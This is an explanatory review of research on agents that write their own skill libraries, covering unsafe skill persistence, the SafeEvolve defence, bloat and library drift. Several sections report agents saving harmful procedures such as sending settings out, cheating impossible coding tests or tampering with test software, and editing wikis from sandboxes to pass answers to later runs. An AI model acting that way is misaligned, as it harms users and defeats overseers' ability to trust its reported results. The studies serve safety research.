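Mao and colleagues ran five published skill-writing methods on each of four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. They also tested the method built into Hermes, for a total of 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there. With a second judge model from a different company, the number that caused harm was 14.

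Harm occurred on 13.1% of new-session tasks on average. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, while the share of useful work completed hardly changed. This is good evidence that the malicious tasks caused most of the later harm.

The same method could cause harm much more often with one agent than with another. AutoSkill caused harm on 14.7% of new-session tasks with OpenClaw and 29.3% with Codex. Another method, SkillOpt, wrote unsafe skills on every agent but caused no harm in any new session, according to the first judge.

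After learning, agents completed more harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more malicious tasks in 17. Of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, 12 also completed more useful work there than the same agent without learned skills. An operator who chose among these methods by usefulness would often pick one that also did harm.

The three-step account doesn't explain every case. With a method called EvoSkill on OpenClaw, the agent caused harm on 28.0% of the 75 new-session tasks but retrieved an unsafe skill on only 25.3%. So in at least two tasks, the agent caused harm without retrieving any skill the judge considered unsafe. Either the judge missed something in the skills, or the model caused the harm without them.

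All 21 combinations used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, to do the tasks and write the skills. Even without learned skills, the model carried out 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks, depending on the agent. A model that refused more of them would have fewer harmful successes to save as skills. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, which is presumably far more than an ordinary user would supply. The finding that all 21 wrote unsafe skills is therefore better evidence about the skill-writing methods than about the risk to a typical user.

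### Harm that appeared before any skill did

A separate experiment varied the number of malicious tasks, using AutoSkill on Claude Code and the built-in method on Hermes. Average harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so the first three tasks accounted for about three quarters of the increase. The same three tasks also raised useful work from 30.0% to 55.3%.

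The starting rate of 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% from the harmless version of the main experiment. The choice of combinations explains part of the gap. The 1.5% is an average over all 21 combinations, while the two used here averaged 4.0% after harmless exposure (2.7% and 5.3%). But in the separate experiment, the same two had rates of 6.7% and 25.3% before any learning. Neither agent had written a skill yet, so both should have behaved like the main experiment's agents without learned skills, which caused almost no harm.

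Chance is unlikely to explain the Hermes figures. Each rate comes from 75 tasks, so Hermes caused harm on 19 tasks with no learned skills but on only four after learning from harmless ones. The separate experiment also has higher rates elsewhere. AutoSkill on Claude Code caused harm on 34.7% of tasks after learning from nine malicious tasks, compared with 16.0% in the main results for what appears to be the same arrangement. Something other than the library probably differed between the two experiments, but Mao and colleagues do not explain what. The rise within the separate experiment is still informative, but its absolute rates are not a reliable measure of the harm a library causes.

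Harm in the new session was similar whether the malicious tasks came first or last, so their presence mattered more than their order. During learning, the harm on harmless tasks was 40.7% when the malicious tasks came first and 19.8% when they came last, as expected, since putting them first meant that more harmless tasks followed the unsafe lesson. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks in the same update didn't reduce the harm.

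### Repairing skills when the agent writes and reuses them

SafeEvolve, the defence that Mao and colleagues propose, adds review and repair to an existing skill-writing method. When the method proposes a skill, a critic model reads it and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second model deletes or narrows those passages but may not add anything. The critic then checks the result, and the two models can repeat the process once. The repaired version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.

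The system also checks skills when the agent reuses them, ranking them by estimated usefulness and risk. After a harmful task, it adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved. It retires a skill once its harm count reaches two or its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills with low usefulness and keeps at most 32.

The skill's history matters because a harmful skill can still cause harm after it is removed. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack called EVOMAL in which the agent imitates a planted skill, saves its own version under a new name and retrieves that version later. A rule like Selm's, which stops a retired skill from returning under its old name, would not block the copy.

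SafeEvolve-UP adds protection for useful work. The deleting model must keep the skill's structure and harmless steps. The system then replays the repaired skill on a small set of harmless tasks and accepts the repair only if usefulness stays above a set threshold. If the repair fails, the system puts the original in a reversible quarantine. If a skill later proves risky, the system first lowers its ranking, then quarantines it, and retires it only if more evidence accumulates.

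The researchers tested both versions on OpenClaw and averaged the results for AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They compared them with two existing security tools for OpenClaw and with a "utility-only" version, which kept SafeEvolve's limits on the library but evaluated skills only by whether they helped with harmless tasks.

| Defence | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in new session | Useful work completed |
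|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Utility-only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the least harm but also the lowest rate of useful work. It had only one fewer harmful task in 150 than SecureClaw, which checks an OpenClaw installation against fixed rules. Retiring skills for safety seems to account for most of the lost useful work. Without that step, useful work rose to 60.7% and harm only to 5.3%, or two more harmful tasks. One likely reason is that the system counts a harmful task against every skill retrieved for it, including skills unrelated to the harm. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieves far fewer unsafe skills, which might matter more over a sequence longer than three tasks.

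Surprisingly, the utility-only filter cut the harm rate from 21.3% to 8.0% without any information about harm. The whole reduction came from EvoSkill, whose harm rate fell from 28.0% to zero, while AutoSkill's rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%. Without a defence, EvoSkill had completed only 40.0% of the useful work in the new session, compared with AutoSkill's 66.7%. EvoSkill's harmful skills were probably also unhelpful, so the filter removed them. AutoSkill's harmful skills were useful, and selection can't remove a bad skill that scores well, as with the exploits in the 100-skill example.

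### A changed objective or an over-general habit

Skill misevolution meets part of the definition of objective drift, since the library stores a lasting change in behaviour. It is less clear that the behaviour has a new aim. One test would be to make the saved address stop working. An agent that aimed to send the project's settings out would look for another route, while an agent with an over-general habit would follow the saved steps and stop when they failed. Mao and colleagues did not run this test.

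The Git case looks more like a habit. A user had told the agent that sending the settings was the team's standard convention, and the later request asked for the "house config-sync". A new employee who looked up and followed the convention might have done the same. The agent wrongly treated one user's instruction as a rule for everybody and carried it out without asking whether it was safe. It no longer behaved safely, even if it was still trying to do what it had been asked.

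Harm also appeared in some quite different tasks, such as setting up containers and build systems. This might reflect a more general aim, but the agent could also have saved a separate recipe for each malicious task, because each episode taught one harmful goal through nine such tasks in varied settings.

The way some of the methods learned is a better argument for a changed objective. On malicious tasks, EvoSkill, SkillsVote and SkillOpt counted completing the harmful objective as a success. EvoSkill learned only from failures, so it treated refusals to do harm as problems to fix, and it had the highest rate of completed malicious tasks on every agent. But SkillOpt used the same definition of success and caused no harm in the new session, while AutoSkill ignored success and failure and caused harm on all four agents. Rewarding harm was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it to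 carry over. On balance, the results suggest over-general habits more than new objectives.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Researchers supplied the harmful tasks in these experiments, but agents can also give each other bad examples. Between late May and late June 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests found they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes. Each agent had to answer a timed series of questions and remembered nothing after its run. Without being told to cooperate, the agents began posting questions and answers for later runs of the same test.

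De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 of the usernames involved. They found that agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each was among those they could see. If a fifth of recent usernames contained the word "Scout", for example, about a fifth of newcomers used it. The wiki worked much like a skill library, because its text remained after the agents that wrote it had gone. The study measured the copying of names and phrases, but not the decision to cheat.

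*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested that decision in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so honest code could not pass. The instructions forbade special handling of test cases and told agents to report any impossible task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

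Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The label affected whether cheating seemed permitted, but the code still showed how to do it. A library that keeps failed skills where the agent can read them may have the same problem. In the condition closest to a self-written library, Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. All 84 copied it when it came from a teammate.

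The tendency to cheat mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, a cheat spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model tested, never cheated.

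A second study found a much weaker effect from a teammate's words alone. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave similar impossible tasks to 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. A scripted teammate said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did, but showed no code. Cheating rose only from 62.9% to 66.2%. Four of the models cheated almost always or never, whatever the teammate did, which left little room for influence. DeepSeek V4 Pro was influenced more, cheating in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% with one that said it had cheated and 45% with an honest one.

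Agents also repeated the teammate's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal practice after the teammate had called it that, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent, and some described it as "the team norm". Ozer and colleagues found no clear sign that cheating spread among the unscripted agents, but very few of those agents posted anything.

Some cheats carry over to new tasks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward two small models for passing tests until the models learned to cheat. They then showed the models' code as examples to fourteen other models working on different problems. With ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in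 0.4%.

The difference from the written notes in Vaid's experiment may come from the kind of cheat. Vaid's agents typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer that one particular test expected, which is useless on another problem. The models that Hu and colleagues trained interfered with the testing software, so their trick worked on any task that used the same software. A trick like this is much more likely to survive in a skill library because it keeps producing passes.

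Hu and colleagues also worked out when a cheat should spread along a chain of agents, each using passing submissions from the one before. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheats among passing submissions at step $t$, $k$ the number of examples each agent sees, $\theta_1$ the chance that it submits a cheat after seeing exactly one, and $u_0$ its success rate without any cheats to copy. When cheats are rare, an agent has about a $kx_t$ chance of seeing one. It then cheats with probability $\theta_1$, while honest submissions pass at rate $u_0$. This gives

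$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Cheating grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out. If they succeed 40% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 and the cheat spreads. The chance of copying a cheat is the same in both cases, but harder tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

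In one set of experiments, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro increased along chains of hard tasks, even after the model that first cheated was no longer involved. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive. Even GPT-5.5, when shown later versions of the code, cheated in 25% to 30% of cases after its first attempt failed and it saw the error messages. An agent that writes its own skills often learns this way, by retrying after a failure with old code in view.

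Asking agents to review their own code reduced cheating in every model tested, though most still cheated sometimes. A separate verifier model, used instead of self-review to accept or reject each submission, blocked most cheats. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its tests, and the strictest ones rejected some honest solutions.

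## Library growth and the bloat of evolved programs

Most of what an agent saves is neither a cheat nor dangerous. It might be another way to read a spreadsheet, or a warning about an error that happened once. Each addition has little effect on its own, but an agent that rarely deletes anything can end up with hundreds of them. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied a similar problem, called bloat, since the early 1990s. Silva and Costa (2009) define bloat as code growth without a matching improvement in fitness.

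Bloat is best known from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Each program is a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and inputs or constants at the leaves. The algorithm starts with random trees, runs each one on some test cases and scores the output. To choose a parent, it typically picks a few programs at random and takes the best one. It then makes a child by crossover, replacing a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another. Users soon noticed that their trees kept growing long after the scores had stopped improving.

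### Four explanations of bloat

The oldest explanation is that useless code protects the program that contains it. Suppose a tree multiplies a long expression by zero. Nothing in that expression affects the output, so a cut there does no harm. The more inactive code a program has, the more likely a random cut is to land in it, and the more likely the program's children are to work as well as it did. Late in a run, almost no child beats its parents, so the survivors are mostly children that are no worse than their parents, and these tend to come from long programs.

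Terence Soule proposed another mechanism, removal bias. Everything below an inactive point in a tree is usually inactive too, so inactive code collects at the tips. Cutting off a small branch is therefore safer than cutting off a large one, while the size of the replacement matters much less. Children that lose a small branch and gain a large one survive more often, so the average program grows.

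Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the protective-code explanation and found it incomplete. They attributed bloat mainly to long programs far outnumbering short ones at every score. The number of possible programs rises roughly exponentially with length, while the share that earns any given score hardly changes once programs are large enough. A search that starts with short programs and accepts anything equally good will therefore wander towards long ones.

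The last explanation, crossover bias, concerns the spread of sizes. Swapping branches doesn't change the average size, since one tree gains what another loses, but it produces many very small trees and a few very large ones. If every operation takes two inputs, the share of trees with $n$ operations approaches

$$\Pr(n) = (1-2p)\binom{2n+1}{n}(1-p)^{n+1}p^n,$$

where $p$ depends only on the average size at the start. Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, started with trees of exactly 15 nodes and ran crossover for 500 generations without selection. The average size barely moved, ending at 14.5, but the spread closely matched the formula. With an average of 15 nodes, the formula predicts that 18% of trees are a single leaf and nearly half have seven nodes or fewer. On most problems, programs that small are useless. Selection rejects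 them, so the parents are larger than average, and the average rises with each generation.

These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict growth under selection. To control growth, *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* (Langdon, 1999) changed crossover so that the new branch was, on average, the same size as the one it replaced. On one curve-fitting problem, the average program after 50 generations had 116 nodes instead of 752. The search still found a solution in 38 of 50 runs, compared with 39 with standard crossover, so the extra code had contributed almost nothing. But the reduced growth fits two explanations, because the new crossover keeps the search from jumping to much longer programs and, as Langdon noted, also suppresses removal bias.

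Dignum and Poli tested crossover bias more directly. They gave every program the same score but stopped any program that had appeared before from becoming a parent. This mostly excluded short programs, which repeat more often because fewer distinct ones exist. Average program size, which would otherwise have stayed level, rose. They then reversed the penalty on a problem with real scores, so that only programs that had appeared before could compete normally, and growth fell sharply. This is good evidence that rejecting short programs can cause bloat. However, Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, acknowledged that crossover bias theory assumes a large population and doesn't explain why short programs are unfit.

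Bloat in genetic programming probably has more than one cause, but most of the mechanisms depend on random cuts, and language models don't edit that way. The explanation most likely to apply to skills is that long solutions outnumber short ones. Langdon and colleagues expected this to affect any search over solutions of variable length unless something favours short ones. Something like removal bias may also apply, because deleting a line from a skill can lose a step that the tests need, while adding a warning seldom makes a test fail. An agent that keeps every edit that passes the tests will therefore tend to accumulate text.

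### How fast programs grow

Langdon (2000), in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, predicted the rate of growth from the shape of the trees. In earlier experiments, trees had gained roughly one level of depth per generation. A large random tree with $n$ two-input operations has an average depth of about

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\pi n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{d^2}{4\pi}.$$

If a tree's depth grows in proportion to the number of generations, its size should grow in proportion to the square of that number. This applies only to trees of well over 1,000 nodes, and smaller trees should grow more slowly.

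Langdon had found that program length over the first 50 generations grew in proportion to the number of generations raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5. Doubling the number of generations makes programs 2.3 to 2.8 times as long at that rate, and would make them four times as long at the quadratic limit. Langdon looked for that limit by running two simple problems for up to 600 generations and allowing programs to reach a million nodes.

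One problem was to find a formula for the curve $x^4 - x^2$. Nine of the ten runs bloated, while the tenth got stuck on a program with three nodes. The average exponent was about 1.0 when measured from generation 12 to 50, but 1.9 from generation 12 to 400, close to the predicted limit. Three runs reached a million nodes before generation 600.

The other problem was a logic circuit in which two inputs select which of four other inputs to output. The exponent rose from 1.25 to only 1.5 after 600 generations. Langdon's explanation is that a random cut in a huge tree almost never changed its output. Whole generations ended up with identical scores, so the algorithm was in effect picking parents at random, and little selection remained to drive growth. If this is right, bloat depends on a score that still distinguishes between programs, and a library judged only by pass or fail might also grow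 more slowly once nearly everything passes. But an agent that saves a skill after every task would keep adding to its library whatever the scores.

### Limits and penalties

The usual remedy for bloat is to limit the depth of program trees, often to 17 levels, or their number of nodes. Populations reach these limits early. On one problem, Langdon correctly predicted that the depth limit would take effect at about generation 12. A depth limit produces bushier trees, which happens to help on some problems. But when the whole population is close to a limit, crossover is tightly constrained and the search may settle on a poor solution.

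Parsimony pressure instead subtracts a penalty for length from each program's score:

$$f_{\text{adjusted}} = f - c\,\ell,$$

where $f$ is the original score, $\ell$ the length and $c$ the size of the penalty. If $c$ is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the population fills with tiny programs that do nothing useful. By the Price equation, when crossover leaves the average length unchanged, selection has no effect on it either if length and adjusted score have zero covariance. This gives

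$$c = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\text{Var}(\ell)}.$$

Recalculating $c$ each generation keeps the expected average length steady.

Dignum and Poli found that a size limit can initially make bloat worse. They evolved programs to check whether four bits contain an even number of ones, with limits of 75 to 150 nodes or no limit. For the first 10 to 15 generations, the most common program length rose faster with a limit than without one. A limit increases the share of very short children, and selection favours longer programs over these. They therefore recommended applying a limit only after the average size passes a threshold. They measured the most common length, which researchers rarely report, so the effect on average length is less clear. Silva and Costa proposed a limit that rises or falls with the best solution found so far.

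A skill library can grow because individual skills get longer or because the agent adds more of them. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *SkillZip* how a skill gets longer when an agent appends a warning after each failure. The same rule ends up in the introduction, in several branches of the procedure and in an example. They found that the text can keep growing after the agent has largely stopped adding new content. This is the closest parallel to bloat in evolved programs. Inactive code in a program tree mainly wastes computing time, whereas a language model has to process the repeated text each time it loads the skill and may miss the instruction that matters.

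### Expert-written and self-written skills

The benchmark results that Jiang and colleagues cited, on skills written by people and by agents, came from an early version of *SkillsBench*. The latest version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed tests to check results on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%.

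Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of those combinations. In each case, the agent did worse than with no skills at all.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

These losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points are much larger than the 1.3-point loss in the early version, but the tasks and models changed between versions, so the difference doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills. The losses are also weak evidence about what happens as a library grows, because no agent learned from its results or built up a library over many tasks. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. In another, a fresh agent tried to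 solve the task with only those skills.

Li and colleagues read some of the runs to see what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened the self-written skills, so their content can't have affected those runs. Something else in the set-up may account for part of the loss. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task. On one task, the agent had already produced and checked a correct 3D file but was still writing a skill when the run ended.

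Some skills contained errors stated as fact. One listed the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a conversion that made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. It is uncertain whether this was an error, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact items the test for one task would check, so it would have been of little use on any other task.

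The benchmark also offers some indirect evidence about size. Tasks with one expert-written skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Very long skills added just 0.7 points, though only five tasks had them. Each group contained different tasks, which might explain the difference in gains.

### Library drift and the Ratchet loop

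Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, looked at what happens when an agent goes on writing skills for many rounds. Let $S_t$ be the set of active skills after round $t$, and $p_0$ the agent's pass rate with no skills. Library drift occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass rate} \mid S_t] < \mathbb{E}[p_0]$$

on a fixed set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens in three stages. The agent first adds skills without checking whether they help. As similar and outdated skills pile up, it finds the right one less often. It then loads misleading skills, which cause failures that look like ordinary bad luck.

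Their remedy, called Ratchet, is a loop in which one unchanging model writes and manages its own skills. For each task, a search shortlists skills that seem relevant, and the model chooses one or none. It then attempts the task in a single step, without running its code or revising its answer. Tests grade the answer, and a log records the result. After each failure, a critic (another call to the model) judges whether the skill helped, hurt or made no difference, and labels the type of mistake. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model follows a skill-writing guide to write a new skill for it.

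Ratchet gives each skill $s$ a contribution score:

$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}.$$

It retires a skill after at least 100 trials if the skill's score is −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or less. It also keeps at most 50 active skills and removes the lowest-scoring one when a new skill would exceed that cap.

The contribution score ignores how often the model would have succeeded without the skill, which is a serious weakness. In the main experiment, the model solved about 26% of the problems unaided. On problems of average difficulty, a skill that changed nothing would score about −0.48. A skill that raised the success rate to 44% would help a great deal, but it would score −0.12 and Ratchet would retire it. A fairer score would compare attempts at the same problem with and without the skill, as SkillsBench does.

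Zhang and colleagues tested Ratchet on 100 short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, after removing those that Claude Opus 4.7 always solved. The agent learned from 60 problems and was tested on the 40 held-out problems in each of 100 rounds. They ran the full system and eight variations three times each. They measured the gain as the average pass rate over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

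| Version | Gain | Test problems given a skill | Active skills at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 | 73% | 50 |
| Skills written but never loaded | +0.002 | 0% | 42 |
| Best search match always loaded | +0.077 | 98% | 42 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 | 80% | 50 |
| Hasty retirement | −0.019 | 19% | 2 |
| No merging of similar failure patterns | +0.374 | 80% | 50 |
| No check for duplicate skills | +0.363 | 70% | 50 |
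| Cap of 100 instead of 50 | +0.317 | 75% | 100 |
| Writing guide updated every ten rounds | +0.372 | 74% | 50 |

The full system's pass rate averaged 58.4% over the last ten rounds, and its gain was equivalent to passing about 13 more of the 40 held-out problems. Despite the results on SkillsBench, this is strong evidence that self-written skills can help when an agent learns from graded attempts.

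The option to use no skill seems to have mattered more than the writing guide, which Zhang and colleagues call the most valuable component because removing it reduced the gain by 0.141. In their results, the gain fell by 0.251 when the model could no longer reject the skill that the search had found. Removing either safeguard against duplicates slightly increased the gain.

### What the experiment leaves open

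None of the eight variations removes the cap, so the experiment does not test the unlimited growth that is supposed to cause library drift. The closest variation doubled the cap to 100, and the average gain fell only from 0.328 to 0.317. The three runs with the doubled cap varied much more, with gains of 0.172, 0.340 and 0.440. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cap mainly makes results more consistent, which is plausible, but three runs are too few to be sure.

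The only version of Ratchet that lost performance ended with just two active skills, the opposite of bloat. This version, called hasty retirement, judged skills after 20 trials instead of 100 and removed those with scores of zero or below. Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of trials, since a useful skill could have an unlucky start. That probably contributed, but they also made the threshold stricter. The new threshold required a success rate above 50%, which would remove many useful skills for problems the model usually fails, however many trials they had. The loss was small, at less than one problem in 40, although it occurred in all three runs.

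The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of retirement either, because no version keeps every skill. Even when the model never loaded any skills, the system retired 15, so it must have retired them for some reason other than poor results. Zhang and colleagues also prove that performance can't fall below a certain level, but with their settings that level is the pass rate without skills minus 35 percentage points, which is below zero for an agent that starts at 26%.

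They acknowledge that they used only one benchmark and one model. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, adds tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

A later experiment supplies the missing comparison with an unlimited library. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly tried to improve a machine-learning program or make code run faster on a graphics processor. It used three models and compared agents with no skills, with an unmanaged library and with various ways of managing one. The unmanaged library improved performance by an average of 2.1% over no skills. Deleting any skill the agent hadn't chosen for five attempts in a row added another 4.1%.

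In one set of runs, the unmanaged library ended with 312 skills, compared with 31 when the agent deleted unused ones. The bloat did some harm, but on average the unmanaged library was still better than none, so the result didn't meet the definition of library drift. Merging similar skills improved on the unmanaged library by only 2.2%, partly because a merged skill could lose details about when it applied. Turning successful skills into permanent rules added 3.0%, though some rules stayed in force after the solution had changed and they no longer applied.

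This comparison is also limited because each task had its own library, which started empty, so every skill was at least about the right task. The strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, chose only about one skill for every two attempts, so a poor library had little chance to do harm. It might do more harm to an agent that carries one library across unrelated jobs.

### Finding one skill among many

Direct tests of retrieval support the claim that agents have trouble with large libraries, but the reported results differ on where the trouble starts. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), two GPT-4o models chose from libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy rose slightly up to about 20 skills and then fell, reaching half its maximum at roughly 84 skills for one model and 92 for the other. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a gentler decline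 for what appears to be the same study, with 78% accuracy at 128 skills and 64% at 256. According to the survey, where accuracy drops depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how distinct the skills are. Models newer than GPT-4o may also handle larger libraries.

*Skill-Use* (2026) found a different pattern in smaller libraries. Adding nine irrelevant skills to the right one visibly reduced performance, especially in weaker models, but going from 10 skills to 30 made little further difference. The agents seldom chose the wrong skill. More often they used none, which is a milder failure than following a misleading skill.

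A library can also grow because the agent writes poor skills. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often, because it tended to save narrow procedures for individual tasks. Capping the library's size wouldn't make those procedures more general, and a cap can also cause forgetting. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents worked through different areas of mathematics in sequence. When the library was full, the system deleted the least-used skills, and the agents gradually lost skills from earlier areas. The best library size therefore depends on how varied the agent's work is and how likely old tasks are to return.

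### How growth affects objectives

Bloat by itself mainly makes an agent less competent. If an agent can't find the right skill among 300 others, it usually does what the model would have done without the library, and it is still trying to do the same job. Bloat in evolved programs also gives no reason to expect a new aim, since inactive code doesn't change what the programs do.

Library growth makes objective drift harder to detect. Li and colleagues found that the main file of a typical published skill is about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words. At that length, 300 skills would total about 270,000 words. A person could read 30 such skills in an afternoon, but would probably only skim 300 and could easily miss one like the skill that regenerated the stored invoices.

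The remedies for bloat may pose a greater risk to objectives than bloat does. Combining a cap with a contribution score makes selection stricter, and earlier examples showed how strict selection can fill a library with exploits. Under Ratchet's rules, a skill that always cheated the tests would have a perfect score, while a skill for honestly reporting impossible tasks would collect failures until Ratchet retired it. Ratchet's Python problems left little room for cheating, because the model had only one attempt and couldn't run anything. But *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that create and retire their own skills assume a reliable measure of success, which many real applications lack. With an unreliable measure, an agent that prunes its library by score could drift faster than one that keeps everything. Deleting unused skills, as Tam and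 colleagues did, doesn't directly reward cheating, but a cheat that the agent kept choosing would still survive.

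## What skills lose when models rewrite them

A skill can get worse even when the worse version doesn't score higher. Each time a model rewrites a skill, it may leave something out, replace an old lesson with a newer one or change a detail by chance. These losses are part of the transmission term of the Price equation, which measures how copies differ from their originals.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

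Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, gave each of six models a set of expert-written skills, each with a one-sentence description of its topic, and told the model to find problems and improve the skill. The model repeated this on its own output for thirty rounds in all, without seeing any tasks, results or comments. The same model then used the rewritten skill as an agent, so a version that suited its habits had a good chance of helping. The setup is fairly realistic, since Hermes also edits skills by default without testing them, although it normally has a recent task to learn from.

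On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty, from 40.2% to 25.7%. All six models scored lower after thirty rewrites, by 10.3 to 23.0 points, though one had gained 2.3 points after the first. Two other sets of questions had the model answer in one step with the skill in its prompt. On logic questions, thirty rewrites cut average accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% that models scored without a skill.

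The lower scores with rewritten skills are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Luna ran all of SkillsBench 16 times with each version and did worse with the rewritten skills every time. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the rewritten ones, while the reverse was true of only two tasks.

### What the model would have written anyway

A model's prior for a skill is what it would write about the topic unaided. To sample it, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills from the same one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's document. They then measured how far any skill $S$ lay from those ten:

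$$D(S) = \frac{\text{mean distance from } S \text{ to the ten self-written skills}}{\text{mean distance between two self-written skills}}$$

Two texts are close if they share many words, with distinctive words counting for more. A value of 1 means $S$ is as close to the self-written skills as they are to one another. The expert skills averaged 1.37. Their rewrites averaged 1.19 after five rounds and 1.22 after thirty, so they moved towards the self-written skills early and then stopped. But pass rates kept falling, so overall similarity could not show which losses mattered.

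The researchers therefore split the expert skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. SkillsBench alone supplied 6,605 items. A judge model counted how many of the ten self-written skills contained each item, and checked whether each rewrite kept the item's full meaning. Across all models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items found in all ten self-written skills survived thirty rewrites, compared with only 23.1% of those found in none. Two other judge models repeated these checks on 20 tasks and also found a large gap.

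Part of the reason is that rewrites drop unfamiliar items more often. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite lost 49.5% of the items outside the model's prior and 23.0% of the rest. Unfamiliar items also seldom come back. Among the items lost in the first rewrite, 30% of those the model sometimes wrote unaided were present again after thirty rounds, compared with 6% of those outside its prior, whose only source had been the expert's text.

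The difference in how often lost items return could by itself cause a wide gap in how many items remain. In a made-up example, each rewrite drops 5% of the items still present. If the model never restores a lost item, $0.95^{30}$ of the original items, or 21%, remain after thirty rounds. If it restores 25% of the missing items each round, the share present settles at $0.25/(0.05+0.25)$, or 83%.

Having a different model rewrite the skill would probably do little to protect it, because the gaps in models' knowledge largely overlap. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with the 48% expected if the two sets were unrelated.

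### Restoring and deleting the expert's items

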